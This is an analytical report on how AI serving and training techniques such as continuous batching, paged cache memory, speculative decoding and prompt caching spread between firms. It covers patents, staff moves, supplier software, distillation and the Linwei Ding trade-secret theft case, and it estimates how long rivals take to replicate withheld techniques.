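Servers process requests in batches so that reading the parameters once produces a token for each request in the batch. In static batching, the older method, a batch runs until its longest answer is complete, and new requests have to wait until then. If four answers need 20, 50, 100 and 400 tokens, the batch runs for 400 steps and has room for 1,600 tokens, but produces only 570.

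Continuous batching changes the batch after every step. When an answer is complete, the server returns it and gives its place to the next request in the queue. Daniel and colleagues, at the software company Anyscale, measured the gain by sending 1,000 requests to OPT-13B on one A100. When the answers varied most in length, a simple static server generated 81 tokens a second. Nvidia's FasterTransformer, which also used static batches but had much better kernels, was four times as fast as the simple server. The fastest server with continuous batching was 23 times as fast as the simple server, though it also managed memory better. When all the answers were short, continuous batching by itself made almost no difference.

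The technique comes from Orca, a serving system described in a July 2022 paper. Its inventors partly withheld it, because they published the idea without the code and had applied for a patent, which belongs to the Korean start-up FriendliAI. Ex Parte's *Friendliai Inc v. Hugging Face Inc* gives the patent's priority date as 3 December 2021, so the inventors had the method at least seven months before the paper appeared.

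Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, launched its Text Generation Inference server (TGI) in February 2023. If TGI had continuous batching from the launch, the reimplementation lag was seven months. The lag was at least three months, because Song's *Text Generation Inference* dates the start of the project to October 2022, and at most eleven, because Anyscale's tests confirm that TGI had the feature by June 2023. With an open version to study, others found the method easy to copy. Anyscale rewrote the core of TGI's batching in plain Python and matched its speed.

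Nvidia was slower than Hugging Face, although it had far more engineers. It released continuous batching in October 2023, 15 months after the Orca paper, in a free library called TensorRT-LLM. It had already been developing the library with customers, so a private version existed earlier. Nvidia reports that continuous batching and better kernels together at least doubled throughput on an H100. Low demand probably explains part of the delay, because few firms had to serve large numbers of answers of unpredictable length before ChatGPT appeared, four months after the Orca paper.

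In July 2023 FriendliAI sued Hugging Face for infringing the patent, alleging that Hugging Face had copied the method from the Orca paper. A year later Hugging Face asked the US patent office's appeal board to review the patent. The companies settled confidentially on 8 January 2025, and the court case ended without costs to either side, according to MSPoweruser's *Hugging Face & FriendliAI settle zero-dollar patent infringement lawsuit*. Docket Alarm's *Hugging Face, Inc. v. FriendliAI Inc* shows that the board closed its case before deciding whether to review the patent. Nobody ruled on whether Hugging Face had copied anything or whether the patent was valid. AIwire's *FriendliAI and Hugging Face Announce Strategic Partnership* (2025) reports that the companies announced a partnership two weeks after settling.

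A patent holder has to disclose the method and rely on the courts to stop others from using it. FriendliAI's patent did not visibly slow anyone down. Nvidia released its version less than three months after FriendliAI sued, and every serving engine benchmarked in SemiAnalysis' *Continuous batching* now uses the technique.

### Paged cache memory

Continuous batching can help only while there is memory for another request. Earlier servers gave each request a contiguous block of memory big enough for the longest text the model could handle. If that limit was 2,048 tokens, a request that ended up with 250 used only 12 per cent of its block. Kwon and colleagues found that only 20.4 to 38.2 per cent of the cache memory in existing systems held real data.

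Their solution borrows a method called paging from operating systems. The server cuts each request's cache into blocks of 16 tokens, puts the blocks wherever there is space, and keeps a table of where they are. It adds a block only when the last one is full. The 250-token request takes 16 blocks, or 256 places, and wastes six. Looking up the blocks makes the attention kernel 20 to 26 per cent slower, but so many more requests fit into memory that the server as a whole is much faster.

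Kwon and colleagues, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, built this into a server called vLLM. They compared it with several others:

| Compared with | vLLM's gain |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face's Transformers library | 8.5–24 times the throughput |
| TGI, before it had paging | 2.2–3.5 times the throughput |
| FasterTransformer | up to 22 times the request rate |
| Orca, if it reserved the maximum length | 2.7–8 times the request rate |
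| Orca, if it knew each answer's length in advance | 1.7–2.7 times the request rate |

The two Orca rows describe imitations that Kwon and colleagues wrote because they could not get Orca's code. They had to guess how the original assigned memory, and the size of the gain over Orca depends heavily on that guess.

vLLM's developers used it privately for only about two months. It had been serving the public chatbots of LMSYS, a research group, since mid-April 2023, and halved the number of GPUs they needed. The developers released the code in June with a launch post, *vLLM*, which puts the remaining memory waste at under 4 per cent. This was an open release after a short delay, and the paper came out only in September.

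Hugging Face added paged attention to TGI before the paper on the technique came out. *huggingface/text-generation-inference v0.9.0* lists it among the new features. That version preceded version 1.0, whose licence had led a rival host, DeepInfra, to announce its own branch of the code by 9 August. Hugging Face therefore adopted the technique at most seven weeks after vLLM's release. Nvidia included paging in TensorRT-LLM in October, four months after vLLM's release.

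The new licence was a mild attempt to hold something back. According to Hugging Face's *huggingface/text-generation-inference v1.0.0*, anyone could still read the code, but a company needed a separate agreement to sell a hosted service built on it. Borisov (2023), in *Fork of Text Generation Inference*, explains that DeepInfra would continue developing the earlier code under the old licence. Hugging Face could restrict only its later versions, and vLLM was a free alternative.

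### Speculative decoding

Batching fills the idle arithmetic units with other users' requests. Speculative decoding uses them to speed up a single answer. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. With five guesses, the steps are:

1. The draft model writes five tokens one after another, which is quick because it has few parameters to read.
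2. The large model processes all five together. This takes about as long as producing one token, since most of the time goes on reading the parameters.
3. The server goes through the guesses from left to right. If the large model gives a guess the probability p and the draft model gave it q, the server keeps the guess with probability p/q, or always if p is at least as large as q.
4. At the first rejection, the server discards the remaining guesses and draws a replacement from the tokens that the draft model had made too unlikely, in proportion to p − q. If it keeps all five, it draws a sixth token from the large model's probabilities.

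The result has exactly the same probabilities as the large model's own output. Suppose only two tokens are possible, A and B. The large model gives A 60 per cent and B 40, while the draft model gives A 80 and B 20. The server keeps three quarters of the draft model's A proposals, so A appears 60 per cent of the time. The server replaces the rest with B, which raises B from 20 per cent to 40.

In this example the server accepts 80 per cent of the guesses. If every guess has that chance, independently of the others, one pass of the large model yields on average

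1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ + 0.8⁵ = 3.69 tokens.

The first term is the token that the server always gets, and each later term is the chance that the large model accepts one more guess. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, derive the general formula, (1 − αᵞ⁺¹) ÷ (1 − α), for an acceptance rate α and γ guesses. If each run of the draft model takes 5 per cent as long as a run of the large one, five runs add a quarter to the time, and the speedup falls to 2.95. The large model also does about 1.6 times as much arithmetic per token, because it processes guesses that the server discards. The method therefore works best when batches are small and the hardware has spare computing capacity.

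In November 2022, Leviathan and colleagues at Google reported that the method made an 11-billion-parameter model for translation and summarising run two to three times as fast. Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind described nearly the same method in February 2023, in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter draft model for the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla and got speedups of 1.9 to 2.0 times on news summaries and 2.5 times on computer code, where the next token is often easy to guess. The gains can be smaller in other tests. *Unlocking Efficiency in Large Language Model Inference* (2024) compares methods on the open model Vicuna-33B and finds speedups of roughly 1.3 to 1.8 times for this kind of drafting.

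The DeepMind team states that it worked "concurrently and independently". That makes this a case of rediscovery, but not between competitors, since Google's parent company owned DeepMind. The two papers were published less than three months apart, and we can't tell from the dates which team had the method first. Part of the idea was older. *Speculative Decoding*, from a different group, had applied speculative execution to text generation in March 2022, and the DeepMind paper traces related methods back to 2018.

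Both papers on speculative decoding print the algorithm in full, so outsiders had little to work out. Hugging Face offered a version in May 2023, six months after Google's paper, and described it in *Assisted Generation*. *Looking back at speculative decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2024) reports that by December 2024 Google was using the technique in its search engine's AI Overviews and that it had spread across the industry.

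LMSYS's *From research to production* (2025) explains how Google's cloud service later came to offer EAGLE-3, an improvement by outside researchers. EAGLE-3 replaces the separate draft model with a small addition to the large one, 2 to 5 per cent of its size, that guesses upcoming tokens from the large model's internal values. This makes decoding two to three times as fast.

### Prompt caching

Many requests begin with the same text, such as a company's instructions or a long document that a user asks several questions about. A token's keys and values depend only on the tokens up to that point, so prompts with the same beginning have the same cache for that beginning. A server that keeps that cache can skip most of the prefill the next time. The match has to start at the first token, because a change there alters the keys and values of every token after it.

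The idea of reusing the cache for text that prompts share was public by 2023. Kwon and colleagues tested it on translation, using prompts that all began with the same instructions and examples. Their system, vLLM, handled 1.67 times as many requests as an idealised version of Orca when the prompts shared 80 tokens, and 3.58 times as many when they shared 341, though some of that gain came from paging. They did not keep the cache between turns of a conversation, because other requests needed the space. At OPT-13B's memory use per token, the cache for a 100,000-token document would take up about 82 GB, so a firm that offers to keep caches between requests needs cheap storage or a model that produces a smaller cache.

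Four developers of closed or hosted models turned prompt caching into a product within five months. Google announced its version in May 2024, DeepSeek launched one on 2 August, Anthropic followed on 14 August, and OpenAI did so in early October. In *Prompt caching with Claude*, Anthropic promises customers savings of up to 90 per cent and responses up to 85 per cent faster on long prompts. None of these firms had to publish its serving code, but each had to explain the feature and its price to customers on pages that rivals could also read.

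Anthropic launched prompt caching 12 days after DeepSeek, but that gap is very unlikely to be a replication lag. Willison (2024), a software developer, noted that customers had to switch the feature on with a label containing the date 31 July. If Anthropic settled the design on that date, it did so two days before DeepSeek's launch. Anthropic must have had a working system for some time by then, and any of the other firms might have too. A firm can also cache prompts to cut its own costs, charge every customer the full price, and tell nobody. A launch date gives the latest time by which a firm had the technique, and it depends as much on billing and marketing as on engineering.

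Prices are even easier to match. When Anthropic introduced a 50 per cent discount for requests that could wait up to 24 hours, OpenAI and Google already offered the same discount (Willison 2024, *Anthropic*). The three firms' discounts more likely match because the firms compete than because their costs are the same.

### Separate machines for prompts and answers

Prefill keeps the arithmetic units busy, while decoding mostly waits for memory. When one chip does both, a long new prompt can delay other users' answers. Disaggregated serving runs the two phases on different groups of chips. One group processes the prompt and sends the cache to the other, which writes the answer. For a prompt of 2,048 tokens on OPT-13B, the 1.6 GB of cache would take about 37 milliseconds to send over a link that carries 45 billion bytes a second, roughly the time of two decoding steps.

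*DistServe*, a paper by researchers in China and California, presented a system in January 2024 that processes prompts and generates answers on separate chips. The system cut the cost per request by a factor of up to 7.4 while keeping response times within set limits. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model, published 11 months later, describes the same division, with at least 32 chips for prompts and 320 for answers.

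Adoption in open software took longer. *Reasoning Language Model Inference Serving Unveiled* (October 2025) found, 21 months after *DistServe*, that vLLM supported only one prefill worker paired with one decoding worker. For reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer, this setup performed worse than not separating the phases, because the decoding worker was overloaded while the prefill worker was mostly idle. By February 2026, recent systems had adopted the separation, according to *DualScale* (2026).

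### What prices and response times give away

The dates allow a rough comparison:

| Technique | What became public | Early version elsewhere | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous batching | paper without code, July 2022 | Hugging Face, February 2023 | about 7 months |
| Speculative decoding | paper with the full algorithm, November 2022 | Hugging Face, May 2023 | about 6 months |
| Paged cache memory | working code, June 2023 | Hugging Face, by August 2023 | at most 7 weeks |
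| Separated serving | paper, January 2024 | DeepSeek, by December 2024 | at most 11 months |
| Prompt caching | product feature, May 2024 | OpenAI, October 2024 | 5 months, to the last of the four firms |

Paging spread fastest, and its inventors had released working code. It was no more visible to customers than the other techniques, because a server with more spare memory looks the same from outside as one with more chips. Separated serving directly affects response times but spread slowly, probably because testing it takes a cluster and coordinating it takes a lot of software. The other techniques needed little hardware (Anyscale ran its throughput tests on a single A100), and any company that hosted open models would save money as soon as it switched. These differences in disclosure and cost explain the lags fairly well, even without considering what customers could see.

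Visibility probably did matter for prompt caching. Customers could ask a supplier why it lacked a discount that its rivals offered, and anyone could detect the technique by sending a long prompt twice and timing the first token of each answer. Speculative decoding may also be detectable. DeepMind's figures imply that a server using it writes code faster than prose, so a rival could compare its speed on predictable and unpredictable text. Such a test would show only that the technique was in use. A low price reveals even less, since it can come from better software, a smaller model, newer chips or a willingness to lose money.

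A firm can also avoid giving these signals by keeping its prices and response times unchanged and using the chips it saves for research. It can also use fast decoding in reinforcement learning, where a model trains on answers it has generated itself, and customers would notice no difference.

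## How withheld techniques reach rivals

Even if a firm disguises the prices and response times that could reveal a technique, rivals can still discover it themselves, hear that it exists, hire someone who knows it, get an equivalent from a supplier, or steal it. These routes carry very different amounts of information, from the fact that something works to thousands of pages of design documents.

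### How fast secrets leak in other industries

In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published data from 100 American firms on how quickly technical information reached their rivals, a question that nobody had studied systematically before. Rivals generally knew about a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. They generally knew the details of a new product or process, including how it worked, within about a year.

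A rival that knows how a process works still needs more time and money to build it. The year that Mansfield estimated for this knowledge to reach rivals therefore ends roughly when the work of reimplementation begins.

Techniques for training models are processes rather than products, because customers buy the model's answers and never see how the developer trained it. Ganglmair and Reimers, in an economic model of the choice between patents and secrecy, assume that processes are on average less visible than products. Visibility makes a patent easier to enforce and a secret harder to keep, so the inventor of a process should value secrecy more than the inventor of a product does. They find this consistent with survey evidence, including a 1987 study by Levin, Klevorick and colleagues of how well patents and other methods prevent imitation in different industries. American manufacturers later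 used secrecy much more for products too.

This suggests that systems techniques should leak more slowly than Mansfield's average. But AI researchers at rival firms often know one another, and many still publish, which should speed leaks up. Mansfield's average covers industries of the 1980s, so we can't use it to tell which effect is larger.

### Independent work on the same bottleneck

A rival working on the same problem may find the same solution without any leak, and trade secret law does not protect the first inventor against that. Google and DeepMind published speculative decoding within three months of each other, though they had the same owner. The Chinchilla scaling laws, which tell a developer how to divide its computing budget between a larger model and more training text, are a case between competitors. People at Anthropic and OpenAI knew these laws before DeepMind published them,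 according to Buck and Anders in *How useful is the information you get*, an essay on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. DeepMind therefore found the laws even though two rivals had withheld them completely. The essay gives no dates for the private discoveries, so it is unknown how much later DeepMind made its own.

Cottier estimated, however, that GPT-3 arrived 11 months earlier than specialists would have expected, with a 90 per cent interval of 5 to 17 months. He took this as a sign that no other group was about to produce an equivalent independently. He thought the most likely reason was that OpenAI was willing to spend more on computing than its rivals.

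Systems techniques seem closer to the Chinchilla case. Slow links and idle chips cost every large developer money, and engineers can measure where the time goes on their own clusters. Firms' work overlaps less when they have different hardware or budgets. DeepSeek had to work around the imprecise 8-bit addition of its H800s, a problem that a firm with newer chips might never have looked at. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) adds that developers with little computing power have more reason to try risky methods that could save a lot of it. A firm whose training runs are many times larger loses more when such a method fails, so it may keep using methods it already knows.

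### News that something is possible

Sometimes a rival can replicate a technique after learning only that it is possible. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one developer succeeds, the others know that the effort can succeed and assign more people to it.

Cottier's best guess is that knowledge of GPT-3 brought forward the work on large language models at Google and DeepMind by six months, with a 90 per cent interval of 1 to 18 months. He could not separate the effects of inside knowledge, the paper and the excitement that followed. Geoffrey Irving, who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, told him that DeepMind staff had started scaling up their models before GPT-3 came out, and that GPT-3's release gave the organisation a push. OpenAI had tried to avoid hype in the paper, and public interest rose sharply only when people with access to the model began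 posting examples of what it could do.

AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, gives a better idea of how much information rivals need. DeepMind held back some details at first, presenting its results in late 2020 and publishing the full method in July 2021. The same day the method was published, a small academic team published a similar program called RoseTTAFold. According to Epoch AI, the team knew some general features of AlphaFold 2's architecture, such as its use of attention and the kind of data it took in, but not the exact architecture, the measures of error used in training, or the other training methods.

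Working from those hints, RoseTTAFold's designers took seven months to build a program that scored about 80 per cent on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90 for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half as much computing, so its designers might have narrowed the gap with a longer training run. Epoch AI still guesses that AlphaFold 2 was more efficient.

The third case is o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train it to work through a problem at length before answering.

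| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| by November 2023 | OpenAI has an early version, known as Q* |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview |
| about two weeks later | Anthropic has reimplemented the method, according to a rumour that Epoch AI finds believable |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek releases its reasoning model, R1 |
| May 2025 | an updated R1 closes the remaining gap to o1 on a set of benchmarks |

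OpenAI withheld the technique completely for ten months, during which no other firm released a comparable model. It then withheld the technique partially, selling access to o1 while keeping the training method secret. DeepSeek had a rival product, R1, four months later, about 14 months after OpenAI's first known private version. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) counts 8½ months from o1-preview to an open model that fully matched it on benchmarks.

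DeepSeek probably already had something to build on in September. OpenAI had published a paper on rewarding the steps of a solution and had hired Noam Brown, which Cloutier and colleagues take as signs of an interest in reasoning. By the middle of 2024 every major developer was publishing research on letting models compute for longer before they answer. The four months therefore measure how long DeepSeek took to finish once o1 had shown that the approach was worth finishing. The ten months of secrecy may also have achieved less than it appears, because nobody outside the rival firms knows how far they had got by then.

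All three cases concern models or training methods, and the announcements made rivals want an ability they had not thought possible or worth the money. News of a systems technique should have a smaller effect, since every developer already wants cheaper training. In the closest parallel, the next large model known to have used 8-bit training came 13 months after Inflection AI announced its use of the technique.

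News that a technique works probably matters more when the technique is expensive to test. A developer may hesitate to tie up ten thousand chips testing a new way of splitting a model, but it may decide the test is worth running after seeing a rival's published utilisation figure. Once work has started, a systems technique can be quicker to copy than a reasoning model. Engineers can check a kernel in minutes, while copying a new training method requires another training run, which Epoch AI suggests might take about three months.

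### Staff who move and people who talk

Researchers who change employers can't lawfully take the code with them, but they remember what worked and what failed. Papers seldom report failures, and knowing about them can save the new employer months of experiments. Buck and Anders guess that a technical employee has more than half of the inside information that the company's chief executive has and a well-connected outsider lacks. Because the knowledge arrives with the researcher, the remaining delay is the time the new employer takes to rebuild the technique in its own software.

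Hiring probably brings more techniques to the richest firms than it takes from them. Some researchers have left OpenAI for Mistral AI, a French company with much less computing power, but many others have left universities for the large developers. Epoch AI reports that a junior research scientist earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

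Staff can also pass on information without leaving. Buck writes that he often hears good gossip about one AI company from friends at another, and that researchers occasionally volunteer what look like important commercial secrets. He estimates that, overall, insiders get information about two and a half months before someone like him. People at two leading developers told Cottier that information sometimes leaks between peers. He also noticed a press article that seemed to describe DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, 11 months before OpenAI announced it.

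Gossip mostly conveys the same kind of information as an announcement, only earlier. The software for a cluster of ten thousand chips is too complex to explain in a casual conversation, but some kernel improvements can be described in a sentence. For example, an engineer advised to remove the check that makes threads wait for one another in an attention kernel could try it the same afternoon.

Gossip is also unreliable. Buck and Anders have heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew how to train reasoning models. A firm can overestimate how far its secret has spread as easily as underestimate it, and either mistake would distort its decision about whether to keep withholding the technique.

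### Suppliers and shared software

A rival can get the equivalent of a secret technique by updating a software library, without knowing the secret exists. Cottier calls the wider process a diffusion cascade. One firm keeps a model and its tools private, and other firms publish code, data or results that each fill part of the gap, until a group that could not have built everything itself can replicate the model. Nvidia's Megatron-LM filled part of the gap for GPT-3, and its users included Meta, EleutherAI, AI21 Labs and the international BLOOM project. A graduate student who had replicated the earlier GPT-2 said that a high-school student could replicate GPT-3 with Megatron-LM and enough money.

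Chip makers teach their customers because it helps sell chips, and companies that rent out chips have a similar incentive. CoreWeave lent hardware to EleutherAI for free, partly to learn what people need to train large models. It planned to use what it learned to buy more chips and rent them to others. A developer that withholds a technique may still show its cloud supplier which links, storage and chip layout the technique requires, and the supplier can offer the same setup to its next customer. Contracts can forbid a supplier to disclose a customer's software, but it is harder to stop the supplier's engineers from using what they learned to build better clusters.

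Supplier software releases are the route with the clearest dates. Software that combined three kinds of parallelism was free to download about three and a half months after OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. The supplier sets the schedule for such releases, so a rival can't hurry them and the withholding firm can't delay them.

### What a product gives away

Rivals can infer something about a product's design from its speed. Epoch AI infers from how fast OpenAI's "mini" models run that they may have several times fewer parameters than the models they came from. Such estimates can't separate the model's size from the quality of the serving software and the type of chip, and they don't show how the model was trained. The model's answers don't reveal how efficiently it was trained either, because they are the same whether training ran at 20 per cent utilisation or 40.

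Rivals can copy a model's abilities more directly by collecting its answers and training their own model on them, which is called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude, and Epoch AI calculates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens. The evidence on how much this helps is incomplete, but Epoch AI thinks it could reduce the computing a rival needs severalfold. The answers contain no information about how Anthropic trains or serves Claude. Still, keeping a technique secret protects a firm less than it appears to, because a rival that can get similar abilities with a fraction of the computing has less need for the technique that made the original model affordable.

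### Theft and the case of Linwei Ding

Theft can reveal more detail than any of these routes because the thief gets the documents themselves. The best-documented case concerns systems techniques that Google had withheld. Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer for its supercomputing data centres. From about May 2022 to April 2023, he pasted text from internal documents into the notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. The government counted 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*.

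The stolen material covered most of what a rival would need to know about Google's clusters. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* lists the design of Google's TPU chips and GPU systems, the software that lets the chips communicate, and the software that joins thousands of them into one supercomputer. The material also described a network card that Google designed for fast traffic between machines.

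While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese startup, and in 2023 he founded his own, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. He promised potential investors an AI supercomputer based on Google's designs. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned within two weeks. The authorities arrested him in March 2024, nearly two years after the first uploads.

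In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned the espionage convictions because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He let the trade-secret convictions stand, although he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (quoted in Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

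On 1 September a judge sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison, two years of supervised release, and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing against his conviction. In October the US government sanctioned Zhisuan and four entities connected with MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up investor (China Money Network, *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets*, 2026).

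Prosecutors and the defense disagreed about how much time the files would have saved. Prosecutors told the jury that the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" of a system that had taken Google more than ten years to build, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). Ding's lawyer answered that Ding had never used the documents, passed them on or tried to sell them. If the lawyer is right, there is a date when the information left Google but no date when a rival had a working equivalent, so the case can't be used to measure replication lag.

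Ding's case also gives little idea of how common theft is or how well it usually works. When Cottier looked into this in 2022, the security specialists he cites could not name a real theft of an AI model, only a staged one in which Microsoft tested its own defences. Successful thieves have good reason to keep quiet, and their victims may too. The thefts on record are therefore mostly ones that somebody detected, which are likely to be the clumsier ones.

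### What slows copying

Documents are of limited use to people who can't fill in the missing details. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reports that Ding told investors he was one of ten people in the world who could replicate Google's AI supercomputing. He had a reason to exaggerate, but the claim would have made no sense as a sales pitch if 14,000 pages were enough on their own. Engineers learn much of this work by running large clusters and dealing with what breaks, and a shortage of such people held back attempts to replicate GPT-3. Hiring an experienced engineer removes this obstacle for a rival, so staff moves matter more than the amount of information one person carries would suggest.

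The technique may also depend on one firm's hardware. Part of what Ding took described chips that Google does not sell, so a company using Nvidia or Chinese chips would have had to work out which ideas still applied and write new code for them. Published techniques can have the same problem. Parts of Nvidia's published 4-bit recipe, for example, failed on AMD's chip. Engineers can sometimes apply an idea to a different type of hardware within a day, but they usually need longer to write the code that makes it fast.

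Then the rival has to test its version. According to Epoch AI, AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments. Even MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers with far less computing power than the leaders, spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs. Epoch AI concludes that they can't be copying enough to avoid the cost of research. Some of those experiments may test the companies' own ideas, so the spending is weak evidence about how hard copying is. But testing parallelism techniques clearly requires hardware, because engineers can test them properly only on a cluster.

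A firm can also divide its secrets so that few employees know a whole technique. Buck and Anders say that AI companies do this to some extent, but Google seems to have done little of it with the documents Ding copied. His lawyers pointed out that more than 160,000 employees could open many of the 105 documents at issue in the trial, and that some carried no notice of confidentiality. However, the people who write kernels, plan how to split computation between chips and run the cluster all need to see one another's work, so restricting access enough to stop an employee like Ding would probably slow down the firm's own engineers.

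The surest protection is to hide that the technique exists. Cottier recommends this for a firm acting alone, together with secrecy about its training tools, its infrastructure and the way it splits models across chips. OpenAI had to give up that protection when it released o1, because the product itself revealed that the technique existed. A firm with a better way of training can sell the resulting model for years without mentioning the method. Systems techniques are therefore easier to hide than new abilities, as long as staff and suppliers keep quiet.

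### Leaks in both directions

Epoch AI argues that copying does little to help developers with a tenth of the leaders' computing power catch up, because the leaders can copy them in return. The leaders can do this most easily when smaller firms publish their models, as DeepSeek does. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If both sides adopt the same improvement, a tenfold gap in computing remains tenfold. As a rough guide to the size of such effects in other industries, Epoch AI cites a finding that a firm's market value rises by 2 to 3 per cent when firms with similar technology raise their research spending by 10 per cent.

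Cloutier and colleagues are less confident that the leaders can keep their lead. They found that open models took about half as long to catch up in each successive period. Open models took 8½ months to catch up with o1, but Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months, and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 in six. These comparisons use benchmarks, which developers can train for, and Cloutier and colleagues still prefer a closed model for daily work. Distillation may account for much of the improvement, so the shorter times don't show that systems techniques are leaking faster.

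A leak can return the gap between two firms to its size before the discovery and still matter to a firm that wants slower progress. Suppose the leader has 100 units of computing power, a smaller rival has 10, and the leader finds a technique that doubles effective compute. While the technique stays secret, the leader has 200 units of effective compute and the rival has 10. After it leaks, the rival has 20, so the ratio is back to ten to one, but the rival can now train a model that was out of its reach before.

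Epoch AI's argument is not reassuring when the firms are of similar size. If two developers have 100 units each and one has a private technique that doubles its total, it leads by 200 to 100. After a leak, both have 200. Large rivals also have the chips to test what they hear, the money to hire people who know the technique, and engineers who were probably already working on the same bottleneck.

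## Estimating the lag from the cases

There is no recorded case of a systems technique that one frontier developer kept completely secret and a competitor later found unaided, with dates for both its first use and its rediscovery. Such a case would be the ideal evidence on how long rivals need to catch up. The dated cases are a mix of papers without code, short periods of secrecy and open releases. Two of them, OpenAI's o1 and DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, aren't systems techniques, but they are among the few well-dated cases of a firm holding something back.

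| Technique | Withholding | Lag that the dates allow | What set the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's training software, 2020 | partial: paper without code | reimplementation: 3½ months (11 for a faster version) | Microsoft and Nvidia already published the parts |
| bfloat16, about 2017 | true for a year at most, then open | adoption: about 2 years, to Nvidia's A100 | the next generation of chips |
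| 8-bit training, 2022 | open recipe from Nvidia; Inflection AI kept its own private | adoption: 14 months to Inflection-2, 27 to DeepSeek-V3 | new chips, then making training stable |
| 4-bit training, 2025 | open | reimplementation: 8 months, on AMD's chip | reworking the recipe for other hardware |
| Block-wise attention, 2021 | open | reimplementation: under a month | a short program that runs on one chip |
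| FlashAttention, 2022 | open | adoption: at most 14 months | work on the standard libraries |
| Continuous batching, 2021 | true for at least 7 months, then a paper without code | reimplementation: 3 to 11 months, probably about 7 | demand for chatbots |
| Speculative decoding, 2022 | partial at most: paper with the full algorithm | rediscovery: under 3 months between two papers; reimplementation: 6 months | little hardware needed |
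| Paged cache memory, 2023 | true for 2 months, then open | adoption: 7 weeks (Hugging Face), 4 months (Nvidia) | free code and an immediate saving |
| Separate machines for prompts and answers, 2024 | open | reimplementation: at most 11 months; adoption: over 21 months in vLLM | needs a cluster and much new software |
| o1's training method, by 2023 | true for 10 months, then partial | 14 months from first known version to DeepSeek's R1, 4 of them after release | news that the approach worked |
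| AlphaFold 2, 2020 | partial: results before method | reimplementation: 7 months, for a weaker program | hints about the design |

The reimplementation lag is the best documented. In the seven cases, outsiders took from under one month to eleven months to turn a disclosed idea into a working version. Five of the cases took three to eight months.

Adoption lags ranged from under two months to 14 months for software that ran on chips a rival already owned, and from one to three years where rivals had to wait for new chips or reorganise a cluster. The three-year figure comes from Epoch AI and covers the adoption of number formats across the whole field, not only at the frontier.

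A rediscovery lag of 3 to 14 months fits the few available dates, but the evidence is thin. The lower end comes from two teams with the same owner. The upper end comes from o1, and for the last four of those 14 months DeepSeek knew that the method worked. The 13 months between Inflection-2 and DeepSeek-V3 fall inside the range.

### How the record misleads

Somebody chose to publish almost every technique in the table, and a firm loses least by publishing what rivals would soon find anyway. The ranges are therefore probably too short for the secrets a frontier developer guards most closely.

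Medical researchers have a similar problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. Leaving those patients out would make the disease look deadlier than it is. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with this, also counts the time in which nothing happened. Suppose a firm has four secrets. Rivals find three of them after 4, 8 and 12 months, and nobody has found the last after 24. The three known dates average 8 months. If the chance of discovery is the same in every month, a better estimate is the total time at risk divided by the number of discoveries:

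(4 + 8 + 12 + 24) ÷ 3 = 16 months

Survival analysis can also use a range instead of a date, such as the 3 to 11 months for continuous batching. But correcting for secrets that rivals haven't yet replicated requires knowing that those secrets exist. Nobody outside the firms has a list of them for AI techniques, so outsiders can't make the correction.

Launch dates distort the estimated lag because firms have a technique before they announce it. Counting from the inventor's announcement makes the lag too short, and counting to the rival's makes it too long. These errors can be as large as the lags. OpenAI, for example, finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, according to Buck and Anders. The table omits prompt caching because all the dates for it are product launches.

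A replica can also be worse than the original, so the lag depends on how good a copy has to be to count. DeepSeek had a reasoning model four months after o1's release, but took about eight months to match o1 fully. With systems techniques, the shortfall may appear only at large scale. A university that compared ZeRO-3 with Nvidia's combination of methods on 384 chips would have recorded a successful replication and missed the threefold difference on 1,536 chips.

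### How often people discover the same thing

Whether secrecy lasts depends on how likely others are to have the same idea. Sociologists have studied this for a century under the name of multiple discovery. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), Robert Merton argued that a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators have turned their attention to the problem.

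Large AI developers usually meet both conditions. The idea behind FlashAttention probably met only the first for several years, until more people needed to process long texts.

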